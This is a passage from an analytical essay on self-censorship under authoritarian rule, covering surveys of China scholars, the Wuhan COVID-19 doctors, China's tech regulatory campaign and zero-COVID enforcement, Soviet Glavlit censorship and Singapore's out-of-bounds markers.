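
If China posed no threat, the economist would still say nothing, so she is not censoring herself. The historian would presumably go on television. The scholar who avoided Xinjiang to protect sources would go there, so the Chinese state caused the gap in the research even though the scholar behaved well. Protecting sources is a good answer to an accusation of cowardice, but it does not reduce the amount of research lost.

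In practice the motives overlap. A scholar who has friends in Beijing and also needs a visa has two reasons to stay silent, and may not know which matters more. When asked what had a very important effect on their research and publications, 41 per cent of respondents named disciplinary pressures such as tenure and promotion, 35 per cent named funding, and only 20 per cent named political pressure from China. But career pressure and pressure from the Chinese state are connected, because a refused visa can hurt a scholar's chances of tenure if the committee expects fieldwork.

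One result in the survey suggests that job security may matter. Of the assistant professors, most of whom would not yet have had tenure, 20.9 per cent had dropped a project because of its sensitivity, compared with 14.4 per cent of full professors. The question covered whole careers, so the full professors had had much more time to drop one. Tenure may have made them bolder, but they may also have started their careers when China was easier to study, or forgotten projects they gave up decades ago.

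Inside Higher Ed reported in 2018 that Greitens and Truex saw their data as a challenge to the idea that self-censorship comes mainly from careerism. The data show that other motives exist, but not which is most common, because they consist of scholars' own accounts and few people describe themselves as careerists. Truex has since complained, in The College Fix's *China scholars agree self-censorship is a problem in the China field*, that the debate has become about who self-censors when it should be about what to do.

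### After the pandemic

By 2024 Truex thought that events had cut short the survey's "shelf life." In *Researching China in Hard Times*, he explained that the pandemic had kept most foreign researchers out of China through 2022, and that new national security rules could expose them to heavy penalties just for collecting or transmitting data. Chinese people had become more reluctant to give interviews, and those who did were more guarded. He wrote that "we no longer know where the boundaries are" and that the field would have to test them again.

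Severe cases had also become more prominent. In December 2018, months after the survey closed, China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor. In 2019 the Ministry of State Security detained Nobuo Iwatani, a professor of Chinese history at Japan's Hokkaido University. Swissinfo's *Why Swiss China scholars can’t build the China expertise they need* describes laws that let the authorities investigate or detain foreign researchers for possessing "sensitive information". The phrase is as vague as the older ban on "internal" documents. One of the Swiss scholars, Simona Grano, switched her research from environmental governance to China-Taiwan relations in 2016 and gradually reduced her contact with China, because she could no longer ask questions openly.

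The most detailed new figures come from Japan. In March 2025, Ito, Lim and colleagues sent an adapted version of the 2018 questionnaire to China scholars working in Japan. Of the 574 people it reached, 362 gave valid answers (*Research Constraints and Scholarly Response*, Harvard-Yenching Institute working paper, 2026).

| | Greitens and Truex, 2018 | Ito and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 28.6% | 63.1% |
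| Authorities approached a Chinese contact | 12% | 7.7% |
| Temporary detention or physical threats | 2.5% | 3% |
| Described a project differently | 48.9% | 16.6% |
| Made a project less sensitive | 23.7% | 13.8% |
| Abandoned a project because it was sensitive | 15.5% | 10.5% |

The scholars in Japan reported being detained about as often as the earlier group but adapting much less. Political scientists, sociologists and anthropologists reported the most problems and changes, while literary scholars and philosophers reported few of either. About half of the Japanese sample worked in literature, history or philosophy, and 14.4 per cent studied periods before the Song dynasty, which began in 960, so the lower rate of adaptation does not mean that scholars have become braver since 2018. People who work on old texts have less need to adapt, which makes the Tang scholar who cancelled her trip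 in 2001 look unusually cautious by later standards.

The higher response rate also matters because, if scholars with bad experiences were more likely to answer, the 2018 figures exaggerate how common those experiences were. Ito and colleagues add that about half of the 2018 respondents were Chinese citizens, but that survey's tables imply about one in eight. Nationality therefore probably explains less of the gap than they suggest.

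They also found that scholars who had already met an obstacle during their research were the most likely to take precautions, even after controlling for discipline and method. This suggests that many people become careful after something has gone wrong. But precautions can't be only a reaction to personal experience, because 70.7 per cent of respondents had never had an incident during their research. Thirty-two per cent said that the detentions of researchers based in Japan had influenced their choice of topic, 29 per cent their methods and 27 per cent where they published. Those few detentions had influenced roughly ten times as many scholars as had ever been detained or threatened themselves.

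Students may be affected most. Of respondents who supervised graduate students, 43.2 per cent had advised them to take political sensitivity into account when choosing a topic, or to reconsider one. The figure was 58.3 per cent in sociology and anthropology, and even in literature it was 24.1 per cent. Many supervisors have thus given the advice that the Princeton student received in the 1990s. It may be good advice, particularly for a Chinese student who plans to go home. But a student whose supervisor talks her out of a topic before she starts will probably not report an abandoned project in a later survey, so this loss is easy to miss.

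The Japanese figures also show some persistence. Just over a third of respondents had visited mainland China for research since January 2020, and few had left the field. Ito and colleagues call this "Sinological resilience" and attribute it partly to Japan's long tradition of working from texts. They offer this explanation as a hypothesis and doubt that the resilience will last, because the Party is taking more interest in ancient history and classical thought. Such resilience also protects some kinds of knowledge much better than others, so a field can keep publishing about classical poetry while it loses the ability to study village elections.

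### Pressure at home

Scholars abroad also face political pressure at home. Truex complains that American policy circles increasingly treat ties to China as a liability, so both governments may see a China scholar as potentially hostile. He cites a survey of about a thousand Chinese American researchers in which 65 per cent were worried about collaborating with institutions in China. A researcher in this group who drops a Chinese partner may fear the American government rather than the Chinese one.

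The campaign group UK-China Transparency surveyed people in China studies in Britain and reported harassment, surveillance and self-censorship. Times Higher Education's *China’s campus repression being ‘partially replicated’ in UK* (2025) describes the group's finding that Chinese students and academics in Britain face some of the surveillance they would face at home. The Guardian's *UK academics studying topics sensitive to China face harassment, survey finds* (2025) links the pressure to universities' fear of losing funding. People with complaints are more likely to answer such a survey, so it is better evidence of what kinds of pressure exist than of how common they are.

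British scholars disagree about which pressure is worse. Brown (2026), in *The UK is making it impossible to study China honestly*, argues that anyone who does not accept that China is an existential threat risks being attacked as a "panda hugger". Dunning (2026), in *The UK’s China researchers need more courage*, accepts that access to China is important but wants more research on subjects the Party finds contentious. His example of the risks is Anne-Marie Brady, an expert on the Party at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Within about a year, intruders broke into her office twice and burgled her house, Chinese security agents questioned her friends, and a mechanic told her someone had tampered with her tyres.

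Both men could be right, since a scholar can fear both a visa officer and a newspaper. This seriously complicates measuring self-censorship. If one scholar avoids writing anything favourable about China's government and another avoids writing anything critical, both are withholding their views, but the effects could cancel out in a count of published articles.

### Publishers and universities

In the 2018 survey, 18 per cent of respondents said that a publication of theirs had been censored in China, and 36 per cent of these had received no warning. Another 8 per cent believed that political concerns had affected a funding decision. Scholars who had problems with the Chinese government most often answered "None" when asked what support their own institution had given.

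Cambridge University Press publishes *The China Quarterly*, which later published Greitens and Truex's article. In August 2017 the press agreed to a Chinese request to block articles from the journal on its website in China. The historian James Millward published an open letter against the censorship on 19 August, and by 21 August the *Washington Post* had reported that the press had restored access after a backlash. Because the press was complying with an explicit request, this was not anticipatory obedience.

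Like a platform deciding whether to remove a doubtful post, the press had other business in China to protect, while the scholars whose articles it blocked did not. The backlash made complying less attractive. But the reversal happened in public and concerned existing articles, whose authors could complain. A publisher that quietly turns down a manuscript to protect its business in China faces no such backlash. Other publishers came under similar pressure that autumn, and the *Financial Times* reported in November that they were divided over how to respond.

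Sheffield Hallam University in northern England gave up much more. Laura Murphy, a professor of human rights there, led research on the forced labour of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in Xinjiang. According to Human Rights Watch's *Chinese Government Threatens Academic Freedom in the UK* (2025), Chinese state security officers reportedly interrogated one of the university's staff in Beijing, and a Chinese company named in a report sued the university for defamation in Britain. Times Higher Education's *Sheffield Hallam apologises to China scholar over publication ban* (2025) reports that the university refused to publish a study by Murphy in late 2024. In February 2025 the university took earlier reports off its website and, according to Hawkins's *University halted Uyghur study after China demand* (2025), ordered Murphy to stop her research on supply chains and forced labour in China.

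*UK university caved to China pressure over forced labour research* reports that Murphy hired human rights lawyers and forced the university to back down. The university apologised to her. Her lawyers, Leigh Day, said that internal documents they had obtained through freedom of information requests linked the restrictions to direct threats from Chinese state security.

The scholars' dispute over motives reappears here. The BBC's *Professor Laura Murphy says her academic freedom was traded for access to the Chinese student market* gives her explanation in its title. The university denied it. Storey's *University chiefs warned over growing 'interference' threats from China* quotes a spokesperson who cites "a complex set of circumstances", including the university's failure to obtain professional indemnity insurance, and says that China is not a significant market for it. Domino Theory's *British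 University Shut Down Xinjiang Research After Pressure From China* reports that the number of Chinese students there had fallen from 785 to 170 by the 2024–25 academic year. The university could therefore have had few Chinese students left to lose, or it could have been trying to win them back. It may also have wanted to protect staff in Beijing, which would be a more respectable reason.

Vagueness explains little of this case. The university faced an interrogation, a lawsuit and an uninsured risk, and it knew exactly which research had provoked them. Institutions, like individuals, can give up lawful research under a clear threat. Such a threat can also spread less visibly through insurance. If insurers refuse to cover research that might bring a lawsuit, a university may drop the next project before anyone in China has complained about it.

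The British government has since tried to help universities resist foreign interference. In early February 2026 the security service, MI5, briefed more than 70 vice-chancellors on the problem, and ministers planned a direct route for universities to report intimidation and censorship. At the same time the government was promoting scientific cooperation with China in fields such as health and agriculture. RUSI's *Who Pays the Price for Managing China-Related Risks in UK Universities?* (2026), a commentary from a British security think tank, argues that universities have to handle these risks at their own expense and with ambiguous guidance. That ambiguity could lead a cautious administrator to turn down a harmless Chinese partnership just as easily as to block a report critical of China.

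## Research and business inside China

Scholars employed in mainland China depend on the state for their jobs and for permission to publish, and companies depend on it for their licences. When they censor themselves, other people can be harmed, such as patients in a hospital that did not report an infection.

### Scholars on the mainland

For years the rules for university teachers were about as vague as the rules for websites. Jue Jiang's *Academic Freedom in China* describes the student informants universities began recruiting in the early 2000s to report on their lecturers. The informants could report almost anything, from course content to classroom equipment. Some professors whom students accused of being "anti-Party" never learned which remark had prompted the accusation, though punishments were rare.

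The rules became more specific after Xi Jinping took power in late 2012. In 2013 universities told their staff not to discuss seven subjects in class, including press freedom, judicial independence and the Party's past mistakes. In 2018 the Ministry of Education ordered every university to draw up a "negative list" of conduct that breached professional ethics. Jiang reports that punishments became more frequent in the same period. A lecturer in 2019 therefore probably knew more about what the state forbade than a lecturer in 2005, and had more to fear. If lecturers became more cautious, vagueness alone cannot be the reason. Some doubt remained, because officials have discretion in judging lecturers' ethics and a bad judgment can block a promotion.

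One study tried to measure the effect on research by comparing scholars at Chinese and American universities. idw's *Disappearing Research* (2025), a notice of a talk by the political scientist Ning Leng, describes the study's interviews and its more than 5,000 hand-coded publications from 1985 to 2022. Ito and colleagues cite the resulting article, by Leng and Elizabeth Plantan, as evidence that Party oversight, cautious publishers and signals from colleagues lead mainland scholars to censor themselves.

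Comparing mainland scholars with scholars in the United States provides a benchmark that a survey of mainland scholars alone lacks. Suppose that 20 in 100 articles on Chinese politics by scholars in the United States concern protest, but only 5 in 100 by mainland scholars. Fear, editors or different interests could explain the gap. If the gap had grown from 5 points in 2005 to 15 points in 2020, a fixed difference in interests could not explain the growth. Even then, the comparison would not distinguish articles that nobody wrote from articles that editors refused.

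Counting topics also misses smaller cuts that leave an article's topic unchanged. Social Science Space's *Academic Collaboration with China is Important. But What's the Price?* (2021) reproduces a request from the editor of a Chinese journal to remove one sentence from an article. The article appeared without the sentence.

Economists have less room for debate than they once had. Decoding China's *Academic freedom* describes economics and political science departments that debated the role of the state before the Party began to tighten control in the late 2000s. Ito and colleagues add that the Party now promotes a "bright future" account of the Chinese economy, which encourages analysts to be optimistic. Readers of an optimistic growth forecast, including officials who rely on it, can't tell whether the economist believes it.

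Sources can also be missing from databases. Glenn Tiffert, then at the University of Michigan, was about to throw away his paper copies of Chinese journal articles from the 1950s because his library subscribed to digital versions. He checked the databases first and, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, discovered how heavily they had been censored. A historian who works only from those databases may write an incomplete account without censoring herself.

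The evidence on where mainland scholars publish is mixed. In December 2020 the Ministry of Education issued an explicit but vague order telling philosophers and social scientists not to "degrade or vilify" China in English-language journals. But universities also reward publication in highly ranked international journals. Quartz's *The two biggest threats to academic freedom have come together in China* reports that mainland submissions to *The China Quarterly* rose in the year after Cambridge University Press blocked and then restored its articles in China. The rise shows that the dispute did not deter mainland authors from submitting to the journal, but not whether they chose safer subjects. The rise also predates the ministry's order.

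Some pressure is direct, and scholars know what they are risking. The Lowy Institute describes a conference before which older scholars received visits and phone calls alluding to pension cuts, while younger ones found their jobs in question. About half of those invited stayed away. Other scholars may not feel that they are giving anything up. *Paradox of Academic Freedom in the Chinese Context* suggests that some, drawing on a Confucian tradition of service to society, may not expect academic freedom as American scholars do. If one of them writes what she believes serves the country, a researcher who compares her work with American publications will wrongly count her as silenced.

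Natural scientists face fewer of these pressures. For *Solving Agency Problems in Chinese Universities*, Kaiser (2026) interviewed 25 scholars who had worked in or on China and surveyed others who had been affiliated with Chinese universities. She concludes that tighter political control has affected the humanities and social sciences more directly, while science and technology have received more support. This fits the written rules, since a chemist can work for a decade without writing about the Party. But a scientific subject can quickly become political, as happened in Wuhan.

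### The doctors in Wuhan

On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, told a chat group of former classmates that seven people linked to a seafood market had SARS, the disease that had spread from China in 2003. The illness was COVID-19, caused by a closely related virus. The police summoned him on 3 January 2020. Zhang and Barr (2021) recount in *Harmoniously Denied* that the police made him sign a statement that he had spread false rumours and "disturbed the social order".

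The police relied on China's law on minor public-order offences, which at the time allowed up to ten days' detention for deliberately disturbing public order by spreading rumours or falsely reporting an epidemic. The law did not define "rumour", so a broad reading could cover any inaccurate claim about a disease. Li had committed no offence under a narrow reading, because he had warned colleagues in a private group and asked them not to pass the message on.

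Two days before they reprimanded Li, the Wuhan police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours about the pneumonia, and state television reported this nationwide. A doctor who saw the report could not tell whether the offence was using the word "SARS", getting a detail wrong or mentioning the outbreak at all. Doctors with early evidence had the most to fear, because early evidence is almost always incomplete. Anyone who waited for the authorities to confirm the outbreak ran no risk of punishment, but by then a warning was much less useful. Nobody can count the doctors who noticed something and said nothing because of the announcement.

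Much of the silence came from explicit orders rather than vague prohibitions. On 30 December Wuhan's health commission forbade anyone to release information about treating the patients without authorisation. Ai Fen, the head of emergency medicine at Li's hospital, had shared the laboratory report that reached him. In March she told the magazine *Renwu* that a hospital official had reprimanded her severely, accused her of spreading rumours and told her to instruct some 200 staff not to discuss the illness.

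Both written rules and guesswork affected Wuhan's COVID-19 case figures. Zhang and Barr cite a *China Youth Daily* investigation which found that in early January some of the city's main hospitals, following guidance from the health commission, drafted reporting standards that excluded most cases. Heads of hospitals also scolded doctors for reporting "too many", so doctors had to guess what number their superiors would accept.

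Local newspapers published little about the coronavirus. A study of official newspapers, cited by Zhang and Barr, found that *Chutian Dushi Bao*, a leading local paper, mentioned it four times between 1 and 20 January. Two of the articles rebuked "rumours" and two were official announcements. A Beijing newspaper, which had less to fear from Wuhan's officials, was the first to question the calm in Wuhan.

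| What people withheld | What lay behind it | Vague offence or direct order? |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings between doctors after the police announcement | The ban on rumours | Vague offence, though nobody knows how many stayed silent |
| Discussion among Ai Fen's staff | An oral instruction from the hospital | Direct order |
| COVID-19 cases in hospital reports | Written standards, and scolding for "too many" | Both |
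| Reports in Wuhan newspapers | Tight local control and concern about stability | Probably both |
| Unapproved papers on the origin of the virus | A later directive from the Ministry of Education | Direct order |

On the evening of 20 January Xi publicly acknowledged that the outbreak was serious, and reported cases rose sharply. Zhang and Barr argue that cases rose because his statement made it acceptable to record more of them. That is probably part of the explanation, but the virus was also spreading and hospitals were getting better at testing for it.

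On 28 January, five days after Wuhan went into lockdown, China's Supreme People's Court published a commentary on its WeChat account about the eight people whom the police had punished for spreading rumours. The commentary said that the new disease was not SARS, but that their claims were not entirely made up. It added that the public might have been better off believing the "rumour" and starting to wear masks, disinfect and avoid wildlife markets. It recommended tolerance where information was basically true, the person had no malicious intent and the message did no serious harm.

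The court's commentary criticised the police, but it gave doctors less protection than it seemed to. Its three conditions were clearer than the word "rumour", yet a doctor with seven suspected cases could not know whether her warning would prove basically true. The commentary was also not a ruling, and the police initially decide whom to summon. Li died of COVID-19 on 7 February. In March, central government investigators found the reprimand improper, and the Wuhan police withdrew it and apologised to his family.

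Censorship of discussion about the virus continued after the court spoke. According to a study that Zhang and Barr cite, WeChat added 516 word combinations about the virus to its blocklist in the first fifteen days of February, compared with 132 in all of January. The Ministry of Education later required scholars to report papers on the origin of the virus to its office. The directive disappeared from the Chinese web after CNN reported it, but Zhang and Barr's contacts said the vetting continued and covered both natural and social science. This was direct control, and it reached virologists because their subject had become part of a dispute between China and the United States.

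Zhang and Barr go further and argue that the losses may be permanent. They infer that probably nobody in China, including the government, knew the true number of early cases after several layers of officials and doctors had each adjusted the figures. The inference is sound for patients whom nobody tested. Withdrawing Li's reprimand could not recover cases that hospitals had never recorded.

### Technology companies from 2020 to 2022

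The regulatory campaign against Chinese technology companies began in November 2020, when regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company linked to the online retailer Alibaba, two days before trading was due to start. Over the next two years companies changed their products, paid fines and announced large donations. The law required only some of these steps.

| Step | Date | What lay behind it | Required? |
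|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba pays a fine of 18.2 billion yuan | April 2021 | Competition law | Yes |
| Tutoring companies teaching school subjects become non-profit | From July 2021 | A directive from the Party and government | Yes |
| Tencent cuts children's playing time to one hour on most days and two on holidays | Announced 3 August 2021 | Criticism in a state-run newspaper | No, it went beyond the rule then in force |
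| Games companies limit children to one hour on Fridays, weekends and holidays | From 1 September 2021 | An order from the games regulator | Yes |
| Tencent pledges 50 billion yuan for "common prosperity" | 18 August 2021 | Xi's remarks the day before | No known order |
| Alibaba pledges 100 billion yuan by 2025 | 2 September 2021 | The same policy | No known order |

Tencent's new limits on children's games are a clear case of anticipatory obedience. On 3 August a state-run newspaper called online games "spiritual opium", and Tencent's share price fell. The same day, the company announced limits stricter than the written rule required. It had guessed the direction of policy correctly, but four weeks later the regulator ordered even stricter limits.

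The donations are harder to interpret. On 17 August a Party committee that Xi chairs called for "common prosperity", a reduction in inequality, and encouraged high earners and companies to give more back to society. Tencent's pledge the next day equaled about a third of its 2020 profit. On 26 August a senior Party economic official, Han Wenxiu, said that donations were voluntary and that China would not "kill the rich to help the poor". Alibaba made its pledge a week later.

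Han did not say in his statement how the leadership would view a company that gave nothing. A tax would have set an amount, but without one a company could only watch what its competitors gave. Alibaba's 100 billion yuan equalled Tencent's total pledges that year, which included 50 billion promised in April for social projects. The April pledge suggests that Tencent was not simply reacting to Xi's remarks. Both companies had commercial reasons to be generous while regulators were deciding their future.

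Officials may also have privately asked Tencent for the donation. Leng's book *Politicizing Business* (2025) argues, according to idw, that the Chinese state routinely solicits political services from companies. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials made such a request without internal records like those that a former employee leaked from Weibo.

In 2024 the *Financial Times* reported, using data from IT Juzi, that the number of start-ups founded in China had fallen from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023. The campaign probably contributed, but these figures don't isolate its effect. The number peaked two years before the campaign, and the pandemic, a property slump and worsening relations with American investors also came during those years. The database also undercounts the newest companies, because it adds companies as they seek money or publicity.

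Investment figures suggest a narrower effect. China's statistics bureau reported that private investment in fixed assets, such as factories and buildings, fell by 0.4 per cent in 2023 but rose by 9.2 per cent excluding property, so private companies were still building factories. These figures are a poor guide to software companies, which need few fixed assets. To isolate the campaign's effect, a researcher could compare funding for online platforms, which the state was punishing, with funding for computer chips, which it was promoting, though some of the difference would come from money moving between the two.

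Beijing tried to reassure companies afterwards. In March 2022 Vice-Premier Liu He promised policies that would support markets, and in July 2023 the Party and government published 31 measures to help private business. IT Juzi's low figure is also from 2023. An entrepreneur deciding whether to found a platform company had to weigh these promises against the regulators' unannounced change of course in 2020.

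### Local restrictions under zero-COVID

Beijing had similar trouble restraining its own officials. From 2020 until December 2022 China tried to stop every outbreak of COVID-19, and local governments added restrictions that the central government had not ordered. The practice was common enough to have a name, *cengceng jiama*, "adding more at every level". In January 2022 the head of Dancheng county in Henan threatened to quarantine and then detain people who "maliciously" came home for the new year from areas with higher infection risk.

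That month the National Health Commission told local governments not to extend travel restrictions on their own authority. In June it published nine prohibitions, including one against restrictions on people coming from low-risk areas. On 11 November Beijing issued a 20-point plan that shortened quarantine and again ordered an end to extra measures. It probably repeated the instruction because local officials had not followed it.

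The November plan had little immediate effect. Shijiazhuang, the capital of Hebei province, ended routine mass testing, but infections rose. Within about a week it had restored testing across several districts and asked residents to stay at home. On 24 November a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi killed ten people. Many Chinese people believed that lockdown barriers had trapped the residents, which officials denied. Protests followed in several cities. On 7 December the central government dropped most of its own restrictions, and within days cities closed testing booths and stopped checking health codes.

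Local officials had been stricter than the 20-point plan required, even though its text was fairly specific. Their behaviour made sense given the punishments they faced. In December 2021 the authorities had disciplined 26 officials in Xi'an for failing to control an outbreak. They sometimes punished excessive strictness too. In January 2022 they suspended the manager of a Xi'an hospital that had turned away a pregnant woman over her COVID test, after which she lost her baby. But a needless quarantine usually went unpunished, whereas an outbreak was hard for superiors to miss.

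The leadership had also not abandoned zero-COVID. The 20-point plan itself told officials to keep to it, and Xi had called in May for a struggle against anyone who doubted the policy. An official who removed a restriction was obeying the order to stop adding measures, but he would have to answer for any outbreak that followed. If lifting a restriction carried a 5 per cent risk of ending his career, and keeping it carried a 5 per cent risk of a reprimand, he would keep it. Telling him again to be moderate would not change his choice unless Beijing also changed the penalties.

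This episode qualifies Zhang and Barr's claim that even the authorities may be unable to contain censorship once officials and citizens practise it at every level. The local restrictions disappeared almost at once when Beijing abandoned the aim behind them, so an authority can stop excessive enforcement if it is willing to give up the aim. But Beijing could not restore lost information this way, or easily reassure investors, whose decisions depend on what they expect regulators to do over the next ten years.

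### Chinese science and AI

China's record in science is the best evidence that the losses stay limited. Kaiser notes that China ranks first in the world for scientific publications and has several of the leading universities, although its academics lack real academic freedom. She credits the way the Party runs universities. Party secretaries and presidents share management and often swap roles, and many academics also hold administrative posts. Where the state and the researchers want the same thing, the Party has no reason to interfere. In 2019, for example, the Party committee at Tsinghua University approved a new school for vehicle research, which suited national industrial policy, the university's prestige and the engineers' ambitions.

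In *Censorship amid academic excellence*, George (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from Singapore, arguing that authoritarian governments restrict a few subjects and generously reward work on the rest. In a 2021 survey of academics in Singapore outside the natural sciences, only 40 per cent considered their own research politically sensitive. He adds that narrow restrictions isolate the people they affect, because colleagues who do not expect to be next often stay out of the dispute.

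AI fits this pattern. Kaiser notes that a 2023 government plan made it a priority, and Xi has pressed for progress in AI and semiconductors. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company founded in Hangzhou in 2023, released a reasoning model that performed close to the leading American ones on several tests. China's content rules restrict such a model's political output but not the mathematics used to train it. DeepSeek also avoided one effect of the earlier campaign because its founder's hedge fund financed it, so it did not need to persuade nervous venture investors.

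China's success in AI shows that vague rules on speech do not necessarily hold back a field that the state clearly wants. It is weaker evidence about how such rules affect founders of online tutoring or games companies, who had no assurance that the state wanted their industries. Publication counts and rankings cover only existing work, so they cannot show how much more Chinese scientists would have discovered under freer conditions.

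Some weaknesses in Chinese research have causes other than political fear. Kaiser describes a funding system biased towards low-risk, applied projects, and evaluations that reward the number of publications. The sociologist Zhao Dingxin resigned as head of his department at Zhejiang University in 2024 after his emphasis on quality over quantity contributed to a disappointing official rating. Party cadres may have used the rating to gain influence, but his difficulties began with producing too little.

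The losses spread when an ordinary subject becomes politically awkward, and research on the 2020 lockdowns suggests how. In September 2020, Zhang and Barr searched two large Chinese databases for work on domestic violence and COVID-19 in China. They found two articles, both about existing law and without data or cases. The search came only months after the first lockdown, so some studies may still have been under way. But Chinese media had reported widely on the rise in domestic violence in other countries, so editors knew about the subject.

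Even the studies that researchers carried out left some questions unasked. Zhang and Barr read 24 surveys of how the public and medical staff had responded to the pandemic. One, of nearly 37,000 people, found that 63 per cent had some degree of anxiety but did not investigate why. Another found that 31.2 per cent of 16,604 respondents wanted to leave infected areas for safer ones, and classed this as "irrational". Both recommended more propaganda. The researchers may have been afraid, in a hurry, or sincerely convinced that the public needed calming, and Zhang and Barr suspect that they might not know themselves. Whatever the reason, health officials trying to help frightened people could not learn from the surveys what those people were anxious about.

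## Is it the vagueness or the severity?

Link blames the silence of Chinese scholars mainly on vague rules. But the Chinese state also punishes some people severely, employs most of the country's scholars and controls access to a market that companies want to stay in. Any of these could make people withhold lawful work even under clear rules. In the example of the 100 topics, vagueness determines how many topics look risky, and the severity of the punishment determines how much risk a writer will accept. Dependence on the state makes a punishment worse, because a writer with only one possible employer loses more by offending it. Commercial interest usually makes a single work less worth defending, because a publisher has other books to sell.

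In his ChinaFile essay, Link writes that the Soviet Union, whose officials listed the phrases they banned, fell far short of China in "psychological engineering". If clearer rules were the reason, Soviet writers should have censored themselves less than Chinese writers did.

### The Soviet list and what it left out

The main Soviet censorship office, Glavlit, did work from a list. In *'Glavlit'*, Vladimirov (1972) draws on years of dealing with its censors as a Soviet journalist. He describes a secret book of more than 300 pages, the "Index of Information Not to be Published in the Open Press", which editors and censors nicknamed the Talmud. Newspapers needed special permission to report an earthquake or a plane crash inside the Soviet Union, a price rise, the earnings of Party officials or the number of crimes in a city. The Index also banned any mention of Glavlit.

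Every publication went through much the same steps. The editors first sent anything about the armed forces, atomic energy or space flight to a specialist censor. They then gave Glavlit two copies of the printer's proofs. The censor checked these against the Index, marked the passages he objected to and discussed them with an editor. He never spoke to the author, and editors had to present his changes as their own. Once they had made the changes, he stamped each sheet "for printing". The printers ran off the edition, and the censor compared an advance copy with the proofs before he stamped it "for the public". A printing works director who started the presses without Glavlit's approval risked up to eight years in prison.

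The Index dealt with facts, and Vladimirov knew of no written guideline on judging a text politically. He concluded from his contacts with censors that Glavlit issued none. The censors developed their political sense in internal seminars, which they seemed to hold almost every day. When he asked why a passage had to go, even a friendly censor would only tell him, "You understand well enough yourself." Li Shaomin got much the same answer from his Chinese captors decades later.

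Soviet journalists therefore faced both fairly clear rules and vague ones from the same censors. They could work right up to the clear ones. For example, the Index banned absolute figures for a factory's productivity, so they reported its successes in relative figures. On politics they had to guess, and editors rarely held out against an objection. Editors had a formal right to refuse, because Glavlit could insist only on cuts that protected military or state secrets. It could "recommend" other cuts, and if an editor refused, it would stamp the text and send its opinion to the Party's Central Committee. Vladimirov knew of one newspaper editor who refused. The paper came out the way he wanted, and he lost his job almost immediately afterwards. Editors who gave way did more than the written rule required, but probably no more than the enforced limit did.

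The clear rules were at least as severe as the vague ones. The Index banned any mention of a national food shortage, so a Soviet reader learned nothing about one, and no journalist's courage or guesswork could have changed that. Vague political judgement left a little more room. When the poet Boris Pasternak died, *Literaturnaya gazeta* had permission to print only a short notice in a single column. The editors placed it beside an article about a foreign poet, with that article's headline, "A Very Great Poet", on the same line as Pasternak's name. The senior censor was severely reprimanded for missing it.

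Soviet writers censored themselves all the same. In 1967 the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn wrote an open letter to the congress of the Soviet Writers' Union, which Vladimirov reproduces. He told the delegates that many of them knew how they had changed chapters, sentences and titles in their own books to get them into print. He also complained that editors rejected outstanding manuscripts by unknown authors solely because these "will not pass". Solzhenitsyn was attacking censorship, so he had no reason to play the problem down, and he gave no count, but the delegates he was describing could have contradicted him.

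Golovskoy (1985), in *Is There Censorship in the Soviet Union?*, explains how this could happen alongside a detailed list. Golovskoy, who had edited two Soviet film journals, argues that editors took over many of the censors' functions during the 1960s and 1970s. The Moscow publishing house Iskusstvo had about 80 editors, who each handled four or five books a year, and at least four people read every manuscript. Editors had to know which writers had emigrated, who had signed petitions and which foreign authors were out of favour. Such information reached the censors' list slowly or never. After editors heard a rumour, with no evidence behind it, that the literary scholar Yuri Lotman planned to emigrate, his articles stopped appearing in the Soviet Union, although the list contained nothing about him.

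Editors had good reason to go beyond the list, because an editor who followed it exactly could still be punished if the Central Committee changed its mind. In one case Iskusstvo had already printed its film annual, *Ekran*, with the censors' approval, when its director learned that the Central Committee had seriously criticised two of the films it covered. The staff tore three articles out of the printed copies and replaced them. The editor and the head of the department received severe reprimands, while the censor who had passed the book was not even scolded.

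Editors were already shaping texts in this way in the 1930s. Mizernaia (2025), in *"Formative Censorship" within "Sovetskii Pisatel'" Publishing House*, used archives to study a leading fiction publisher between 1934 and 1940. Reviewers, editors and even proofreaders altered manuscripts, and individual reviewers could decide whether a book appeared. She also found that arguments and ambitious projects continued there through the worst years of Stalin's terror, even though the state controlled every publisher and punishments were far harsher than anything Golovskoy's colleagues faced.

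Historians disagree about how definite the Soviet rules were. Kamila Kamińska-Chełminiak, in a University of Warsaw article, says that the system had no clear legal framework or consistent rules for controlling the media, and notes that the secret police destroyed much of Glavlit's archive. Vladimirov mostly describes the 1950s and early 1960s, so the rules may have become more definite by then. He and Kamińska-Chełminiak could also both be right about the same years, since a secret list can be detailed without being law. Either way, Link's contrast is too sharp. Most Soviet writers could not consult the list, and it did not cover the political judgements that could ruin them. The Soviet case therefore cannot show how writers behave under clear rules, but it does show that a long, detailed list does little to reassure people whose superiors also punish them for things not on it.

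### Singapore's out-of-bounds markers

Singapore combines unclear limits with punishments that are now mostly much milder. Its politicians call the limits "out-of-bounds markers", or OB markers, a term that the minister George Yeo borrowed from golf in 1991. Unlike the markers on a golf course, Singapore's can't be seen. According to *Subverting Seriousness* (2008), the ruling People's Action Party uses them as informal guidelines alongside its legal restrictions on speech.

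Baildon (2024), who taught social studies at Singapore's National Institute of Education, found it hard to work out what the markers meant for academics. He knew that officials had sued the *Far Eastern Economic Review* for defamation and bankrupted opposition politicians such as J.B. Jeyaretnam through lawsuits. They had also rebuked the novelist Catherine Lim, who in 1994 contrasted the gentle style of the prime minister, Goh Chok Tong, with the sterner one of Lee Kuan Yew. None of these cases concerned a university course or a research paper, so Baildon had to guess what they implied for him. Chinese journalists learn from cautionary tales in much the same way.

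George, Chong and Ang, in *The State of Academic Freedom in Singapore's World-Beating Universities*, describe how the punishments changed. In the 1960s and 1970s the government arrested student activists. Later it gave universities more money and autonomy but kept control through appointments and rules. Academics now mostly report administrative decisions, warnings and "counselling", which many of them suspect come from higher up. Departments also send their hiring recommendations to the Ministry of Education for clearance. If the ministry refuses, it gives no reasons and the candidate cannot formally appeal. The government has neither confirmed nor denied that it vets people politically.

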